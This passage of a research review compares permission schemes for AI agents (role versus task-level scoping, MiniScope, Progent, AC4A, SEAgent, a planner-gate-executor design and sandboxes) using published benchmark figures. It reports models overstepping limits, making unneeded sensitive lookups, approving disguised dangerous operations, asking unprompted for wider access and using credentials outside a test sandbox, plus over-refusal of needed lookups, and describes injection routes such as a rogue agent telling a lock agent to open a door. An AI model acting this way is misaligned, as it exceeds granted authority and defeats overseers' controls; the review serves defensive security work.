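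Zabolotnii measured a similar gap in the coding tests. A model from another vendor wrote 124 further cases blind, including 79 with a fault that the gates should have caught. The gates let through 35 of the 79 (44%), and so did the tuned score, because no decision rule can act on a fault that nothing detects. This shows how much a set of gates can miss when somebody else designs the test, but the cases were synthetic, so 44% is not an estimate of how often gates fail in practice.

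Ng and colleagues propose checking the outcome afterwards, which can reveal some errors in a description. If an agent pays more than the record shows, a bank statement will expose the difference. But nobody can take back a disclosed message, so Wei and Xiong require fresh human approval for irreversible effects, including disclosures. In the email example, however, the approver would see only the permitted recipient, because the effect contract does not mention the analytics company.

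## Experiments comparing role-level with task-level permissions

Task-level permissions require someone to write a contract for every kind of task, whereas most organisations already have roles. Whether the extra work is worthwhile depends on how much unneeded authority a role leaves an agent and how often a tighter limit blocks legitimate work. Excess authority matters more because agents often use it. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test of 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose an over-privileged tool more than 30% of the time, although a less powerful one would have been enough.

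### Six hundred tasks at a fictional company

The most direct comparison of role-level and task-level permissions is *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, which the independent researcher Halil Burak Noyan published in September 2026. It uses a fictional company, TechCorp, with six departments. A language model generated 600 requests that TechCorp's staff might make to an AI agent and labelled each with the smallest set of permissions it needs. The 15 permissions include reading the database, making web requests and sending email outside the company.

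The agent gets a permission for a task only if it passes three layers:

- The role ceiling is a fixed set of permissions for each department.
- The task classifier, a small language model, reads the request and predicts which permissions it needs. Noyan trained it on 500 of the tasks and tested it on the other 100.
- The prohibitions break up risky pairs of permissions. For example, an agent that can read the database loses the right to make web requests, unless the department's work calls for both.

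Each permission belongs to a risk tier based on how dangerous it is. The four permissions in Tier 1 each have a weight of 3, the eight in Tier 2 a weight of 2, and the three in Tier 3 a weight of 1. An agent with every permission therefore has an exposure of 4 × 3 + 8 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 31.

Suppose someone in Data and Analytics asks the agent to add live exchange rates from the web to a sales report. The task needs two Tier 1 permissions, one to read the database and one to make web requests. Their combined weight is 6, while the department's role ceiling has a weight of 22.

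| Permissions the agent gets | Weight | Exposure removed | Can it finish the task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 | 31 | 0% | Yes |
| The role ceiling | 22 | 29.0% | Yes |
| The two it needs and a spare one from Tier 2 | 8 | 74.2% | Yes |
| Exactly the two it needs | 6 | 80.6% | Yes |
| Database access only | 3 | 90.3% | No |

The last row scores best even though the agent can't do the job, because the measure counts every permission removed, whether or not the agent needed it. The amount of exposure removed therefore means little without the share of tasks that lost a permission they needed.

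### How much authority the roles left over

| Layers in use | Average weight left | Exposure removed | Tasks that lost a needed permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role ceiling | 22.35 | 27.9% | 2% |
| Classifier | 4.89 | 84.2% | 21% |
| Role ceiling and classifier | 4.85 | 84.4% | 23% |
| All three | 4.85 | 84.4% | 23% |

These percentages are measured against an agent with all 15 permissions, which makes every layer's reduction look large. A company that already uses roles would measure from the role ceiling, and the classifier removed 78.3% of the exposure that remained under that ceiling.

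The results also allow a rough estimate of how much authority roles grant beyond what tasks need. With the classifier alone, the agent's permissions had an average weight of 4.89, of which 0.53 was unneeded, so the tasks needed at least 4.36. The role ceiling left 22.35, so up to about 80% of the authority an agent held under its role was unneeded. By the same arithmetic, no system could remove more than about 86% of the exposure without blocking work. The classifier is already close to that limit, and its main fault is that it sometimes removes permissions the task needs.

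Narrower roles remove more exposure. The Engineering ceiling has a weight of 26 and removes only 16% of the exposure, while the Legal and Compliance ceiling has a weight of 16 and removes 48%. TechCorp could have removed more by defining narrower roles, at the risk of role explosion. The 27.9% figure describes these six roles and would be different at another company.

Adding the role ceiling to the classifier removed only another 0.2 percentage points. This was not a real gain, because it came from two tasks on which the ceiling took away a permission the classifier had correctly granted.

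### The cost in blocked work

Before running the experiments, Noyan set a standard for using the classifier to restrict agents in a real company. The standard required that fewer than 10% of tasks lose a needed permission and that precision be at least 0.90. Precision is the share of granted permissions that the tasks needed, calculated for each type of permission and then averaged.

The classifier gives a confidence score for each permission, and the agent gets the permission only if the score reaches a threshold. The thresholds are usually higher for the more dangerous tiers. Noyan tried six threshold settings with both the trained classifier and Claude Haiku 4.5, a small general-purpose model from 2025 prompted with written instructions and six examples. The table shows three of the settings.

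| Classifier | Thresholds for Tiers 1, 2 and 3 | Unneeded weight per task | Precision | Tasks that lost a needed permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.42 | 0.941 | 27% |
| Trained | 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 (recommended) | 0.53 | 0.915 | 21% |
| Trained | 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.97 | 0.832 | 16% |
| Haiku | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.67 | 0.895 | 22% |
| Haiku | 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 | 0.91 | 0.865 | 14% |
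| Haiku | 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 | 2.88 | 0.697 | 10% |

No setting of either classifier met the standard. Lowering the threshold saved some tasks but made both models grant more unneeded permissions. The trained classifier's 21% at the recommended setting has a 95% confidence interval of about 14% to 30% with 100 test tasks, so its failure is unlikely to be due to chance. Haiku's best result, 10%, is too close to the limit to tell whether it meets it, but its precision at that setting was far too low.

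In a hypothetical calculation to illustrate the idea, Noyan replaced the classifier's decision about external email with a fixed list of approved cases. This improved both sides of the trade-off, raising precision to 0.940 and lowering the share of tasks that lost a needed permission to 18%, but the result still missed the standard.

Noyan attributes most of the remaining errors to permissions that are too coarse. Permission to read the database, for instance, covers both harmless and sensitive records, and it accounted for a quarter of the unneeded grants. Splitting it by sensitivity would probably reduce those grants, but it is less clear that it would help with the blocked tasks, because the missing permissions were spread almost evenly over twelve of the fifteen types.

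A company could also avoid blocking work by running the system in an observe-only mode, which records the mismatch but doesn't restrict the agent.

### Prohibited combinations

The prohibitions added nothing to the other two layers, because the classifier never granted a forbidden pair to a department without an exemption. When Noyan removed the exemptions from the two database rules, those rules took away a permission in seven of the 100 test tasks, and the classifier had been right to grant it in six of them. The share of tasks missing a needed permission rose from 23% to 28%.

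Noyan then tested the prohibitions as a backup for cases where an attacker gets past the classifier and the agent falls back on its full role. This test used 595 of the 600 tasks, leaving out five that needed a permission outside their department's role.

| Department | Weight of role before and after | Tasks newly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 26, then 23 | 9 of 150 (6.0%) |
| Data and Analytics | 22, then 19 | 28 of 90 (31.1%) |
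| Security | 26, then 23 | 20 of 90 (22.2%) |

The rules changed nothing in the other three departments. In these three, they removed 11.5% to 13.6% of the exposure but greatly limited what the agents could do. For example, the exchange-rate report fails because one rule forbids an agent that can read uploaded files from making web requests. Every department's role includes reading uploaded files, so the agent loses web access even though the task involves no uploaded file.

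A better version would block one permission of a pair only after the agent has used the other. Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 never needed both permissions, so this version would have allowed them. Noyan recommends it but has not tested it.

### A company made to fit its roles

An earlier paper, *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, describes how Noyan built the data. The data initially had 46 conflicts in which a task needed a permission that its department's role did not include. Revising the tasks and the company policy together reduced these to three. This is a sensible way to make a policy consistent, but it also made TechCorp's roles fit its work unusually well, so a role ceiling would probably block more than 2% of tasks in a real company.

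Human reviewers checked the labels on 60 of the 600 tasks. Agreement was 0.967 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. Noyan calculated this after the reviewers had settled their disagreements, so it overstates how often two people would independently choose the same permissions.

The classifier was also trained and tested on the same six departments. It may have learned how TechCorp's policy works, or only which permissions each department usually needs. Training it on five departments and testing it on the sixth would help show which it learned, and Noyan lists this as future work.

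### Roles for the people who use the agent

In Noyan's experiment the role limits the agent, whereas *Securing AI Agents* (Ganie, 2025) proposes RBAC for industrial agents in which the roles belong to people. Administrators can change the system's settings, users can build and run agents, and clients are mostly limited to viewing results. The system checks a person's role before it passes a request to the agent.

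Ganie evaluated the proposal in a small simulation of 200 sessions, 50 of which contained an unauthorised or malicious request, such as a client trying to reconfigure an agent. Role checks blocked 44 of the 50, and adding a two-step login raised this to 49. The average response time rose from 32 milliseconds to 41 with role checks and 55 with both. A correct role check should stop every request that the role forbids, but Ganie doesn't explain how six got through.

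The evaluation gives no figure for legitimate requests that the checks blocked. It also can't show how much excess authority remained, because the design never limits the agent's permissions to what a single task needs. A maintenance engineer's agent would have the same permissions whether the engineer asked it to read a sensor or to prepare a full report.

### Choosing permissions from the agent's plan

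A request such as "tidy up my calendar" does not mention any permissions, which is partly why a classifier makes mistakes. Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, start from the agent's plan instead. The agent lists the operations it intends to carry out, and a solver finds the smallest permissions that cover them. These permissions are the OAuth scopes that services such as Gmail already publish, each of which opens a group of operations. The solver chooses scopes so as to

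minimise Σ cost(v) · x(v), with at least one chosen scope covering each planned operation

Here x(v) is 1 if the solver chooses scope v and 0 if it doesn't, and cost(v) is the number of operations that the scope opens.

Choosing the narrowest scope for each operation does not always minimise the total number of operations opened. Suppose a plan has two operations. One scope covers the first and opens 3 operations in total, another covers the second and opens 4, and a third covers both and opens 5. Choosing the narrowest scope for each gives a total of 7, while the third scope alone opens 5. Such overlaps are common. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 operations can be authorised in more than one way.

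Zhu and colleagues had a language model write about 2,600 requests for ten real services, because real users' requests were not available. They asked five other models to choose scopes for the same plans. The proprietary models found the smallest set of scopes 70–83% of the time, and the open models 20–34%. On tasks that involved several services, GPT-5's choices permitted 1.12 times as many operations as the solver's, and the open model Qwen3-30B's permitted 2.19 times as many. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

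The solver's own answer was the standard for the comparison, so no other method could beat it. Its answers were still far from least privilege in the everyday sense. The scopes it chose allowed around 30 operations on average, because it can only choose from the scopes each service offers. It also treats deleting a file as no worse than reading one unless someone assigns them different weights. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) adds that the MiniScope paper doesn't discuss whether more than one set of scopes can have the lowest total weight. Two sets could tie even though one lets the agent delete email and the other lets it share files.

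Zhu and colleagues ran the solver on the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to other services. These connectors request a fixed set of permissions at the start, which makes them similar to roles. Six of them requested more than their tools required. ChatGPT's Gmail connector, for example, requested scopes that allowed 50 operations when it needed only 32. The extra operations included changing and deleting emails, although the interface described the connector as read-only.

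### Limits inside a single tool

An agent may need to send messages but have no reason to message a stranger. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) therefore limits the arguments of each tool call as well as the choice of tool. For each task, a language model writes a list of rules, such as "read the 20 latest emails" or "send Slack messages only to Alice". An enforcement point blocks any call that no rule allows.

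As the agent learns more, the model can propose new rules. A solver compares the new list of rules with the old one. If the new list allows nothing extra, it takes effect at once. Otherwise, someone must approve it.

Shi and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel, Slack and office tasks. Agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as they did without it, while the attack success rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. A simpler defence, which picked a list of tools before the task began and didn't limit how the agent used them, blocked more legitimate work and let more attacks through, because it could only allow or block a tool entirely. This is good evidence that finer limits need not block more legitimate work than coarser ones, at least on tasks like these.

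It does not show how much unneeded authority remained. In the AgentDojo test, every agent could use all the read-only tools that the researchers considered harmless, whatever its task. Zhou and Zhang argue that evaluations should cover both what agents do and which unauthorised effects are still possible. Progent mainly measured what agents did, while Noyan's study and MiniScope mainly measured which unauthorised effects were still possible, so their results cannot be ranked against one another.

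Sharma and Grossman (2026), in *AC4A*, attach permissions to the data instead of the tool. A user might grant read access to the calendar for June 2026. When the agent makes a call, the application works out what access the call needs, and the system subtracts what the user has granted:

remaining = needed − granted

The call goes ahead only if the grant covers everything it requests. A request to read July's events fails because the grant covers only June, and a request to add an event on 29 June fails because the grant allows only reading. The same permission also works in a web browser, where the system hides the forbidden parts of a page before the agent sees it.

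Sharma and Grossman tested the system in two demonstrations, one a game of noughts and crosses and the other a flight booking that used Outlook Calendar, Expedia and a payment wallet. The system blocked the calls it was meant to block. They report no rates of excess permission or blocked work, and they leave it to others to decide which permissions a task should have. Even a narrow grant can allow more than the task needs. For example, permission to change an event on one day also lets the agent delete a different event on that day, and the permission lasts until the user removes it.

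### Asking a person for more

MiniScope, Progent and AC4A can each ask a person for a missing permission, so a tight limit may cause an interruption instead of a failed task. Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of Gmail use with four kinds of user, from one who always chose "always allow" to one who approved everything case by case. They report that 18% to 60% of requests needed confirmation, depending on the user. In the AgentDojo tests, Shi and colleagues found that 6% of rule changes would have needed approval. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the second counts changes to the rules, and one task can involve several changes.

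Approval protects the user only if the approver sometimes refuses. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that malicious text in a tool's output could lead Progent to loosen its own rules. The solver prevents Progent from doing this silently, but an approver who accepts everything would let the change through. Shi and colleagues deliberately assumed such an approver in their main tests, so the low attack rate there must have come from the quality of the rules the model wrote, not from the approval requirement.

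AC4A has a setting in which a language model works out the missing permissions and grants them immediately. Sharma and Grossman call this setting "not secure at all", apart from the log it leaves. No experiment followed real employees over weeks of permission requests, so nobody knows how soon they would start approving them without reading.

### The role as an outer limit

On Noyan's legitimate tasks, the role ceiling added little to the classifier, blocking only two more tasks. The ceiling is more useful when someone manipulates the task description. The classifier reads ordinary language, so an attacker who can insert a sentence into the request may cause it to greatly overestimate the permissions the task needs. The study included only legitimate tasks, so it did not measure how often this would succeed.

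In the worst case, an attack would make the classifier grant everything, and an agent without a role ceiling would have an exposure of 31. The ceiling would reduce the average by 8.65, to 22.35, and would limit exposure to 16 for Legal and Compliance. However, the agent would complete about two fewer tasks in every hundred. Whether the ceiling is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen and how narrow the role is. It would not help much in Engineering, where the role includes most of the dangerous permissions.

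The case for putting task limits inside a role is therefore that the two kinds of limit fail in different ways. A classifier can tell tasks apart but can be deceived by the wording of a request. A role ceiling ignores that wording, but it applies the same limits to every task. Shi and colleagues offer a similar arrangement in Progent, where an administrator can write general rules that task-specific rules may tighten but not override. A company could put its role limits in those general rules, though Shi and colleagues did not test this.

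There is little evidence of how well this would work in an office, because researchers or language models wrote the tasks in these experiments. Each of Noyan's requests has one correct set of permissions, but a real request may have several, or none that anyone could name in advance. Test designers tend to remove such cases. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* reports that one benchmark, ToolPrivBench, excludes scenarios in which "the privilege contrast is ambiguous". This makes scoring fairer, but it leaves out the tasks on which a permission system is most likely to go wrong.

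Generated tasks also don't match the mix of operations in real work. Zhu and colleagues told their model to cover every operation a service offers, whereas a real employee may use only a handful in a week. An average over such tasks therefore doesn't predict how often a working team would be interrupted. A company could find out by running a classifier in observe-only mode alongside its existing roles and comparing the permissions it predicts with those that successful tasks use.

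## Experiments on privilege escalation and where the check sits

Even a narrow role needs something to enforce it. The easiest method is to write the role's rules into the agent's prompt and rely on the model to follow them. A second model or a conventional program can instead check each action before it takes effect. Researchers have tested all three methods.

### Models that apply the role rules themselves

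In *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025) gave language models the structure of a database, a question in plain English and the permissions of the person asking. If the person's role covered everything the question needed, the model had to write a database query to answer it. Otherwise it had to refuse. Each database had four roles, from one that could read everything to one that could read only a few harmless tables.

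The score combines two rates. Precision P is the share of refusals that were correct, and recall R is the share of forbidden requests that the model refused:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A model that refuses everything has perfect recall but poor precision. The table shows F1 on Spider, the simpler of two database collections, for prompts with no worked examples.

| Model | Decides and writes the query in one step | Checks its own query in a separate step | GPT-4o-mini checks the query |
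|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.797 | 0.877 | 0.877 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (14B version) | 0.832 | 0.849 | 0.883 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.713 | 0.656 | 0.871 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.599 | 0.661 | 0.874 |

A separate check by GPT-4o-mini improved every model's score. When the other three models checked their own queries, the gains were smaller, and Llama did worse than before because about half of its refusals were wrong. Most of the improvement for the weaker models therefore came from the better checker rather than from the separation itself.

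Long policies made the task harder. When GPT-4o-mini both wrote and checked the queries on BIRD, a collection of larger databases, its F1 fell from 0.90 for policies averaging 2,700 characters to 0.69 for those averaging 22,700. Under the long policies it still refused 97% of forbidden requests, but nearly half of its refusals were wrong. Klisura and colleagues also report that it wrongly permitted 33% of queries under those policies, which is hard to reconcile with the 97% figure.

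The correct answers came from a conventional program that compared the tables and columns each question needed with the role's permissions. When permissions are this clear, there is little reason to let a model decide.

Many office rules are less clear. OrgAccess, a 2025 benchmark, tests whether a model can use an employee's permissions to decide if a request should get full access, partial access or none. Easy requests involve one permission and hard ones five. GPT-4.1, one of the strongest models at the time, had F1 scores of 0.25 to 0.27 on the hard requests. When Klisura and colleagues ran the smaller GPT-4o-mini on the benchmark, its average F1 was 0.29 on the easy requests and 0.20 on the hard ones. Adding a checking step raised these to 0.38 and 0.25. Random guessing among three equally common answers would score about 0.33, so part of the problem may be that the models' definition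 of partial access differed from the benchmark's.

Another option is to train the rules into the model. In *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations*, Almheiri, Kongrat and colleagues (2025) trained small models to grant or refuse requests in fictional organisations with 20 roles. The best models were right about 90% of the time, and most models rejected nearly every request from a role that did not exist. But when a role did exist but did not allow the request, the models refused only about 70% of the time on average. One model resisted only 70% of requests that included a false claim of authority or an order to ignore the policy, though this rose to 87% after training on similar examples. Almheiri and colleagues did not test changing roles after training, so the method is a poor fit for roles that change during a task.

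All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones are much more capable. Different tests have measured the same ability in newer models.

### Rules in the prompts of newer models

A hospital agent may have permission to look up patients' names but no reason to do so for a particular task. In *Accessed, never disclosed*, Lee, Banerjee and Lee (2026) gave five models clinical questions about invented patients and a tool that returned the patients' identities. The prompt restricted use of the tool at one of four levels of strictness. They also worded the request in seven ways, one plain and six meant to push the agent towards the tool.

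Stricter prompts greatly reduced unnecessary use of the tool, but three of the five models still broke the strictest restriction occasionally. Claude Opus 4.8 never used the tool on a question that did not need it. GPT-5.5 did so in 20.9% of trials under the weakest restriction and in none under the two strictest. Rates for DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-OSS-120b and Qwen3.6-Plus ranged from 13.8% to 96.9% under the weakest restriction and from 1.3% to 6.7% under the strictest.

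Under the strictest restriction, between 48% and 93% of these three models' unnecessary lookups left no identifying detail in the final answer, so a reviewer who read only the answers would have missed them. All of the lookups that left no such detail came from trials in which the user told the agent to override the policy or claimed, without evidence, that someone had approved the access.

Strict wording can also stop an agent from doing its job. Under the second-strictest restriction, Claude Opus 4.8 skipped 15.4% of the lookups that other tasks required. Lee and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with one phrasing of each request and the other models with five, so the comparison between models is only approximate.

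*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) tested a prompt that required explicit approval before any dangerous action. Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra each judged 150 proposed operations five times. Each time, the model could execute the operation, ask for approval or refuse. Overall, the models permitted 78.1% of the openly dangerous operations and 94.7% of those that disguised a forbidden action.

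These figures count a request for approval as permission, on the assumption that the agent will approve its own request. But a model that asked for approval was following the prompt, so the figures overstate how often the models disobeyed. GPT-6 Astra, for example, never refused, so Jing counts it as permitting every dangerous operation. It chose to execute in 67.3% of all its answers and to ask for approval in the other 32.7%. Even if all those requests concerned dangerous or disguised operations, it would still have executed about 45% of such operations without asking, so the prompt did fail.

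The models were also inconsistent. Jing ran them at their least random setting, but they gave the same answer all five times in only 48.7% to 71.3% of cases, depending on the model. A company that tested its prompt only once on each case could misjudge how well the prompt worked.

### SEAgent's definition of escalation

A check outside the model does not depend on the model's willingness to follow instructions. SEAgent is a check of this kind, which Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, designed to cover several agents working together. They define escalation in terms of the user's request q. Let T(q) be the smallest set of actions that fulfils the request, including messages to other agents. An agent escalates if it takes

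any action a such that a ∉ T(q)

This definition covers much more than using authority that nobody granted. If Ana asks for a draft order and her agent also reads an old contract it does not need, the agent has escalated its privileges, even if her role allows it to read contracts. Like least privilege, the definition is hard to apply directly, because nobody knows T(q) in advance for most requests. SEAgent instead looks for suspicious routes an instruction could have taken to a sensitive tool.

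Ji and colleagues name five routes and tested them to different degrees.

| Route | SEAgent's protection | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A malicious user's own request | Keeps each user's history separate | A design argument, with no experiment |
| Text in a tool's result | Two rules | Two benchmarks |
| Text planted in a reference database | One rule | One benchmark, extended for the purpose |
| A message from another agent | One rule | A case study |
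| The actions of an unverified third-party agent | The same rule | The same case study |

### Rules over a graph of interactions

During each request, SEAgent builds a graph of the users, agents, tools and databases involved, adding an arrow whenever information passes from one to another. Each tool has labels for what it acts on, what it does, how sensitive the action is, and whether its results are private or come from an unchecked source. Agents and databases have similar labels. The rules are a form of mandatory access control, so the agents have no control over the result.

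Suppose a household installs a search agent from an unverified supplier, and the search agent sends the trusted lock agent a message asking it to open the front door. The lock agent has permission to unlock the door, so a check of its role would pass. This is the confused-deputy problem again, with a second agent in place of Hardy's compiler. SEAgent sees the path

search agent → lock agent → unlock door

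and applies a rule that denies any path from an unverified agent to a tool of more than low sensitivity, however many steps lie between them. The lock agent's own authority makes no difference.

A rule can also make SEAgent ask the user, who may block the action, allow it once or always allow that pattern. The last choice adds a permanent exception, so a hurried user can gradually weaken the protection. If no rule matches, SEAgent allows the action, so its security depends on somebody having written a rule for each dangerous pattern and labelled everything correctly.

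### SEAgent's results and costs

Ji and colleagues compared SEAgent with an unprotected agent and with IsolateGPT, an earlier defence that runs each tool in its own compartment under a central planning model. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Test | Unprotected | IsolateGPT | SEAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text in tool results (InjecAgent) | 7–46% | 0% | 0% |
| Text in a reference database, read by the planner | 50–80% | 43–55% | 0% |
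| Text in tool results (AgentDojo) | 39.1% | 0.8% | 0% |

The ranges cover different kinds of harm. IsolateGPT did badly in the second row because its compartments did not protect the planner. SEAgent's zeros are impressive, but they partly reflect how its designers wrote the rules. Every data-theft attack in InjecAgent sends the data by email, and one of SEAgent's four rules stops sensitive personal data from reaching an email tool. An attack that sent the data with another tool would not trigger that rule, though the more general rule about unchecked sources might still apply.

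Ji and colleagues used a different benchmark, API-Bank, to measure how much legitimate work the rules would block. SEAgent wrongly flagged none of the tasks that needed one or two tools and 5.1% of those that needed three or more. The 5.1% amounted to two tasks, both of which looked something up on Wikipedia and then recorded health data or booked an appointment. SEAgent flagged them because it treated Wikipedia as an unchecked source. Ji and colleagues would label Wikipedia as trusted, but anyone can edit it, so that label would expose the agent to the attacks the rule was meant to prevent.

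SEAgent clears the agent's context after every request and uses a language model to retrieve relevant history for the next one. With this memory component on, 50.0% of SEAgent's tool calls in two-tool tasks were correct, compared with 74.4% for the unprotected agent. SEAgent did slightly better than the unprotected agent on the other tasks, so the averages were closer, at 68.3% and 73.0%. SEAgent also used about a third more tokens, and the simplest tasks took 5.8 seconds instead of 1.8.

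SEAgent's overhead looked lower with several agents. On simulated travel and mortgage tasks, it used about a third fewer tokens than an ordinary group of agents and met more of the users' goals. However, the researchers did not enforce any access rules in those runs, so the gains must have come from the memory component. The graph check added less than a hundredth of a second. No experiment measured how often the rules would block useful work between agents.

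### Escalation without an attacker

Ji and colleagues assume that agents do not escalate "unless prompted by external adversarial input". This makes the problem manageable by letting SEAgent concentrate on untrusted sources and the paths that lead from them. But the assumption fits awkwardly with their own definition, which counts any unnecessary action as an escalation. In the tool-choice test that Parkinson and colleagues cite, agents often chose a more powerful tool than they needed.

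The hospital experiment gives more direct evidence. When a user made a plain request that put no pressure on the models to use the identity tool, three of Lee and colleagues' models still used it unnecessarily in 0.3% to 1.3% of trials under the three stricter restrictions. In Jing's sandbox tests, an agent that couldn't carry out an operation asked for wider access unprompted, and failed only because nobody was there to grant it. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that its models sometimes used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened test sandbox, though its newest models did so far less often than an earlier one.

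So the assumption is reasonable for studying prompt injection but unsafe as a general description of agents. If an agent overreaches while working only with trusted material, most of SEAgent's rules never apply, and the system allows the action by default. The rule about emailing private data still applies, whatever the source of the instruction. A fixed limit on the agent's permissions would also hold, because it does not depend on why the agent acted.

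### Separating the planner from the executor

Jing's main experiment puts four components between the agent and the computer's operating system. A planner drafts each action. A policy gate, which is a conventional program with 17 rules, allows the action, denies it or asks a person. An executor runs only what the gate or the person has approved. An auditor later reviews the log. In early versions, the log lost some records when several processes wrote to it at once. Jing compares the arrangement to the Three Departments of imperial China, in which one office drafted orders, a second reviewed them and a third carried them out.

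If nobody answers a request for approval in time, the system denies it. Each approval covers the exact content that will run, and works only once. Jing added both restrictions after tests showed they were needed. An early version checked only the description of an action, so the content could change between approval and execution. That version blocked 61.3% of altered actions and similar misuses of approval. Checking the content again just before it ran raised this to 90.3%. Another version accepted the same approval more than once and stopped only 77.8% of attempts to reuse one. Making approvals single-use raised this to 100%.

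The benchmark has 313 cases: 54 normal tasks, 74 openly dangerous operations, 122 disguised forbidden operations, 31 attempts to misuse approvals, and 32 faults such as a missing policy file. Five of the disguised operations could not have run on any system, which leaves 117 of that kind. Jing tested eight versions of the system, and the table omits two of the early ones.

| Version | Disguised operations that succeeded | Normal tasks denied |
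|---|---|---|
| No checks | 115 of 117 (98.3%) | 0% |
| A gate that reads the text of commands | 51 of 117 (43.6%) | 0% |
| Only requests in a fixed format | 4 of 18 (22.2%) | 0% |
| All four components | 36 of 117 (30.8%) | 0% |
| The same, with a last check of the content | 36 of 117 (30.8%) | 0% |
| The same, inside an operating-system sandbox | 9 of 117 (7.7%) | 6 of 54 (11.1%) |

The third row is not comparable with the rest, because most of the disguised operations cannot be written in the fixed format.

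### What the gate and the sandbox each contributed

The number of successful attacks fell by 106 between the first row and the last. The simple gate accounts for 64 of these, the rest of the architecture for 15 and the sandbox for 27. Those 27 were three-quarters of the attacks that had got past everything else. A gate has to recognise a forbidden action however the agent expresses it. The sandbox restricts which parts of the disk the agent's programs can change, so the wording of the command matters much less.

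The 7.7% comes from a model of how the sandbox should behave. Jing also ran 94 of the disguised operations against the real sandbox. Of the 66 that gave a usable result, five (7.6%) had an effect. The closeness of the two rates is a coincidence and does not confirm the model. The model had predicted that five of the 94 would succeed, but none of them was among the five that did.

Of the five operations that had an effect, three deleted files inside the agent's own workspace, which the sandbox permits, and a fourth was hard to interpret because of leftover files. In the only real escape, the agent deleted a decoy file outside the workspace. In a paired test, 45 of 88 operations that ran with the sandbox off failed to run with it on, and none did the reverse. This is the strongest evidence that the sandbox helps, because nothing else differed between the two runs.

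The system was less effective against openly dangerous operations than against disguised ones. It let through 17 of the 74 openly dangerous cases (23.0%), compared with 78.1% for models with only a prompt. Both figures count a request for approval as permission. The comparison is rough because the sets of cases overlap but are not the same. For disguised operations, the full system let through 7.7%, compared with prompt-only rates of 89.8% for Claude Opus 5, 94.9% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 100% for GPT-6 Astra.

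However, the full system denied six of the 54 normal tasks. With so few tasks, the true rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 22%. All six had passed the gate, but the sandbox then blocked them, mostly because the gate and the sandbox had different lists of where the agent could write. A company could avoid some of these denials by making the lists match.

The number of normal tasks the prompt-only models blocked, at most one of 30, understates how much they would interrupt users, because it again counts a request for approval as permission. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash asked for confirmation in 62.7% of its answers on normal tasks and Claude Opus 5 in 28.0%, and a real user would have had to answer all of those requests. The models' decisions also cost an average of $0.22 each, whereas the gate uses no tokens.

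The tests also found four defects in the system's own code that nobody had noticed when reviewing the design. One was a programming error that made the gate always refuse certain legitimate requests, which made the system look safer than it was. A team that tracked only the number of blocked attacks would have had no reason to investigate.

### The cost of a sandbox in ordinary work

Jing's 54 normal tasks are too few to show how much operating-system limits hinder normal work in general. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) tested 12 coding agents on 89 tasks, first with full control of the computer and then under two stricter policies. One policy only removed administrator rights, while the other also limited network access to an approved list and made most of the disk read-only.

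Under the strictest policy, every agent completed fewer tasks and spent more on each.

| Agent's model | Change in tasks completed | Change in cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | −7.1 percentage points | +167.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −18.0 percentage points | +16.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −18.3 percentage points | +21.4% |

Under the restrictions, Grok 4.5 lost the fewest tasks but spent far more on each, while GPT-5.6 Luna spent little extra and failed more often. Each agent tried each task only three times under each policy, so small differences between agents mean little.

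Seven of the 89 tasks had no solution that complied with the strictest policy, which could account for up to 7.9 percentage points of the loss. The rest came from tasks that were still possible. Most of the extra failures were wrong solutions or runs that timed out, and few agents stopped early.

For GPT-5.6 Luna, removing administrator rights alone accounted for 15.3 of the 18.0 points lost under the full set of restrictions. For Grok 4.5, it lowered the score by 9.0 points, slightly more than the full set did. These losses are striking because running programs without administrator rights is about the most basic form of least privilege. One possible reason is that nobody told the agents about the restrictions, so they discovered each one only when a command failed. A company could describe the limits in the prompt and leave enforcement to the operating system. Davidovich and colleagues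 did not test this, but if the prompt were wrong or the agent ignored it, the operating system would still enforce the limits.

### Agents that approve one another's requests

Separation of duty assumes that the person who approves an action is independent of the person who proposed it. Agents, unlike people, can in effect approve their own requests "by routing through each other", according to an industry analysis that Jing quotes. Two agents may have separate identities and roles but run on the same model and read the same injected text, so a single deception could control both.

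Ji and colleagues' case study shows how easily this could happen. The lock agent opened the door because another agent asked it to, without checking whether the user wanted it open. If the agent had been able to approve purchase orders, the same kind of message could have led it to approve one. Ji and colleagues reproduced the problem in several multi-agent frameworks, including one in which agents send messages to a single recipient instead of the whole group.

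A more independent approver may help. Lee and colleagues collected the lookups that DeepSeek V4 Pro proposed under their strictest restriction and had different gates decide which to allow. All the gates had the same written test of whether a task needed the patient's identity.

| Gate | Unnecessary lookups allowed, of 1,356 | Necessary lookups blocked, of 3,832 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, checking its own proposals | 12 | 48 |
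| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 22 |
| A fixed rule based on the type of task | 0 | 0 |

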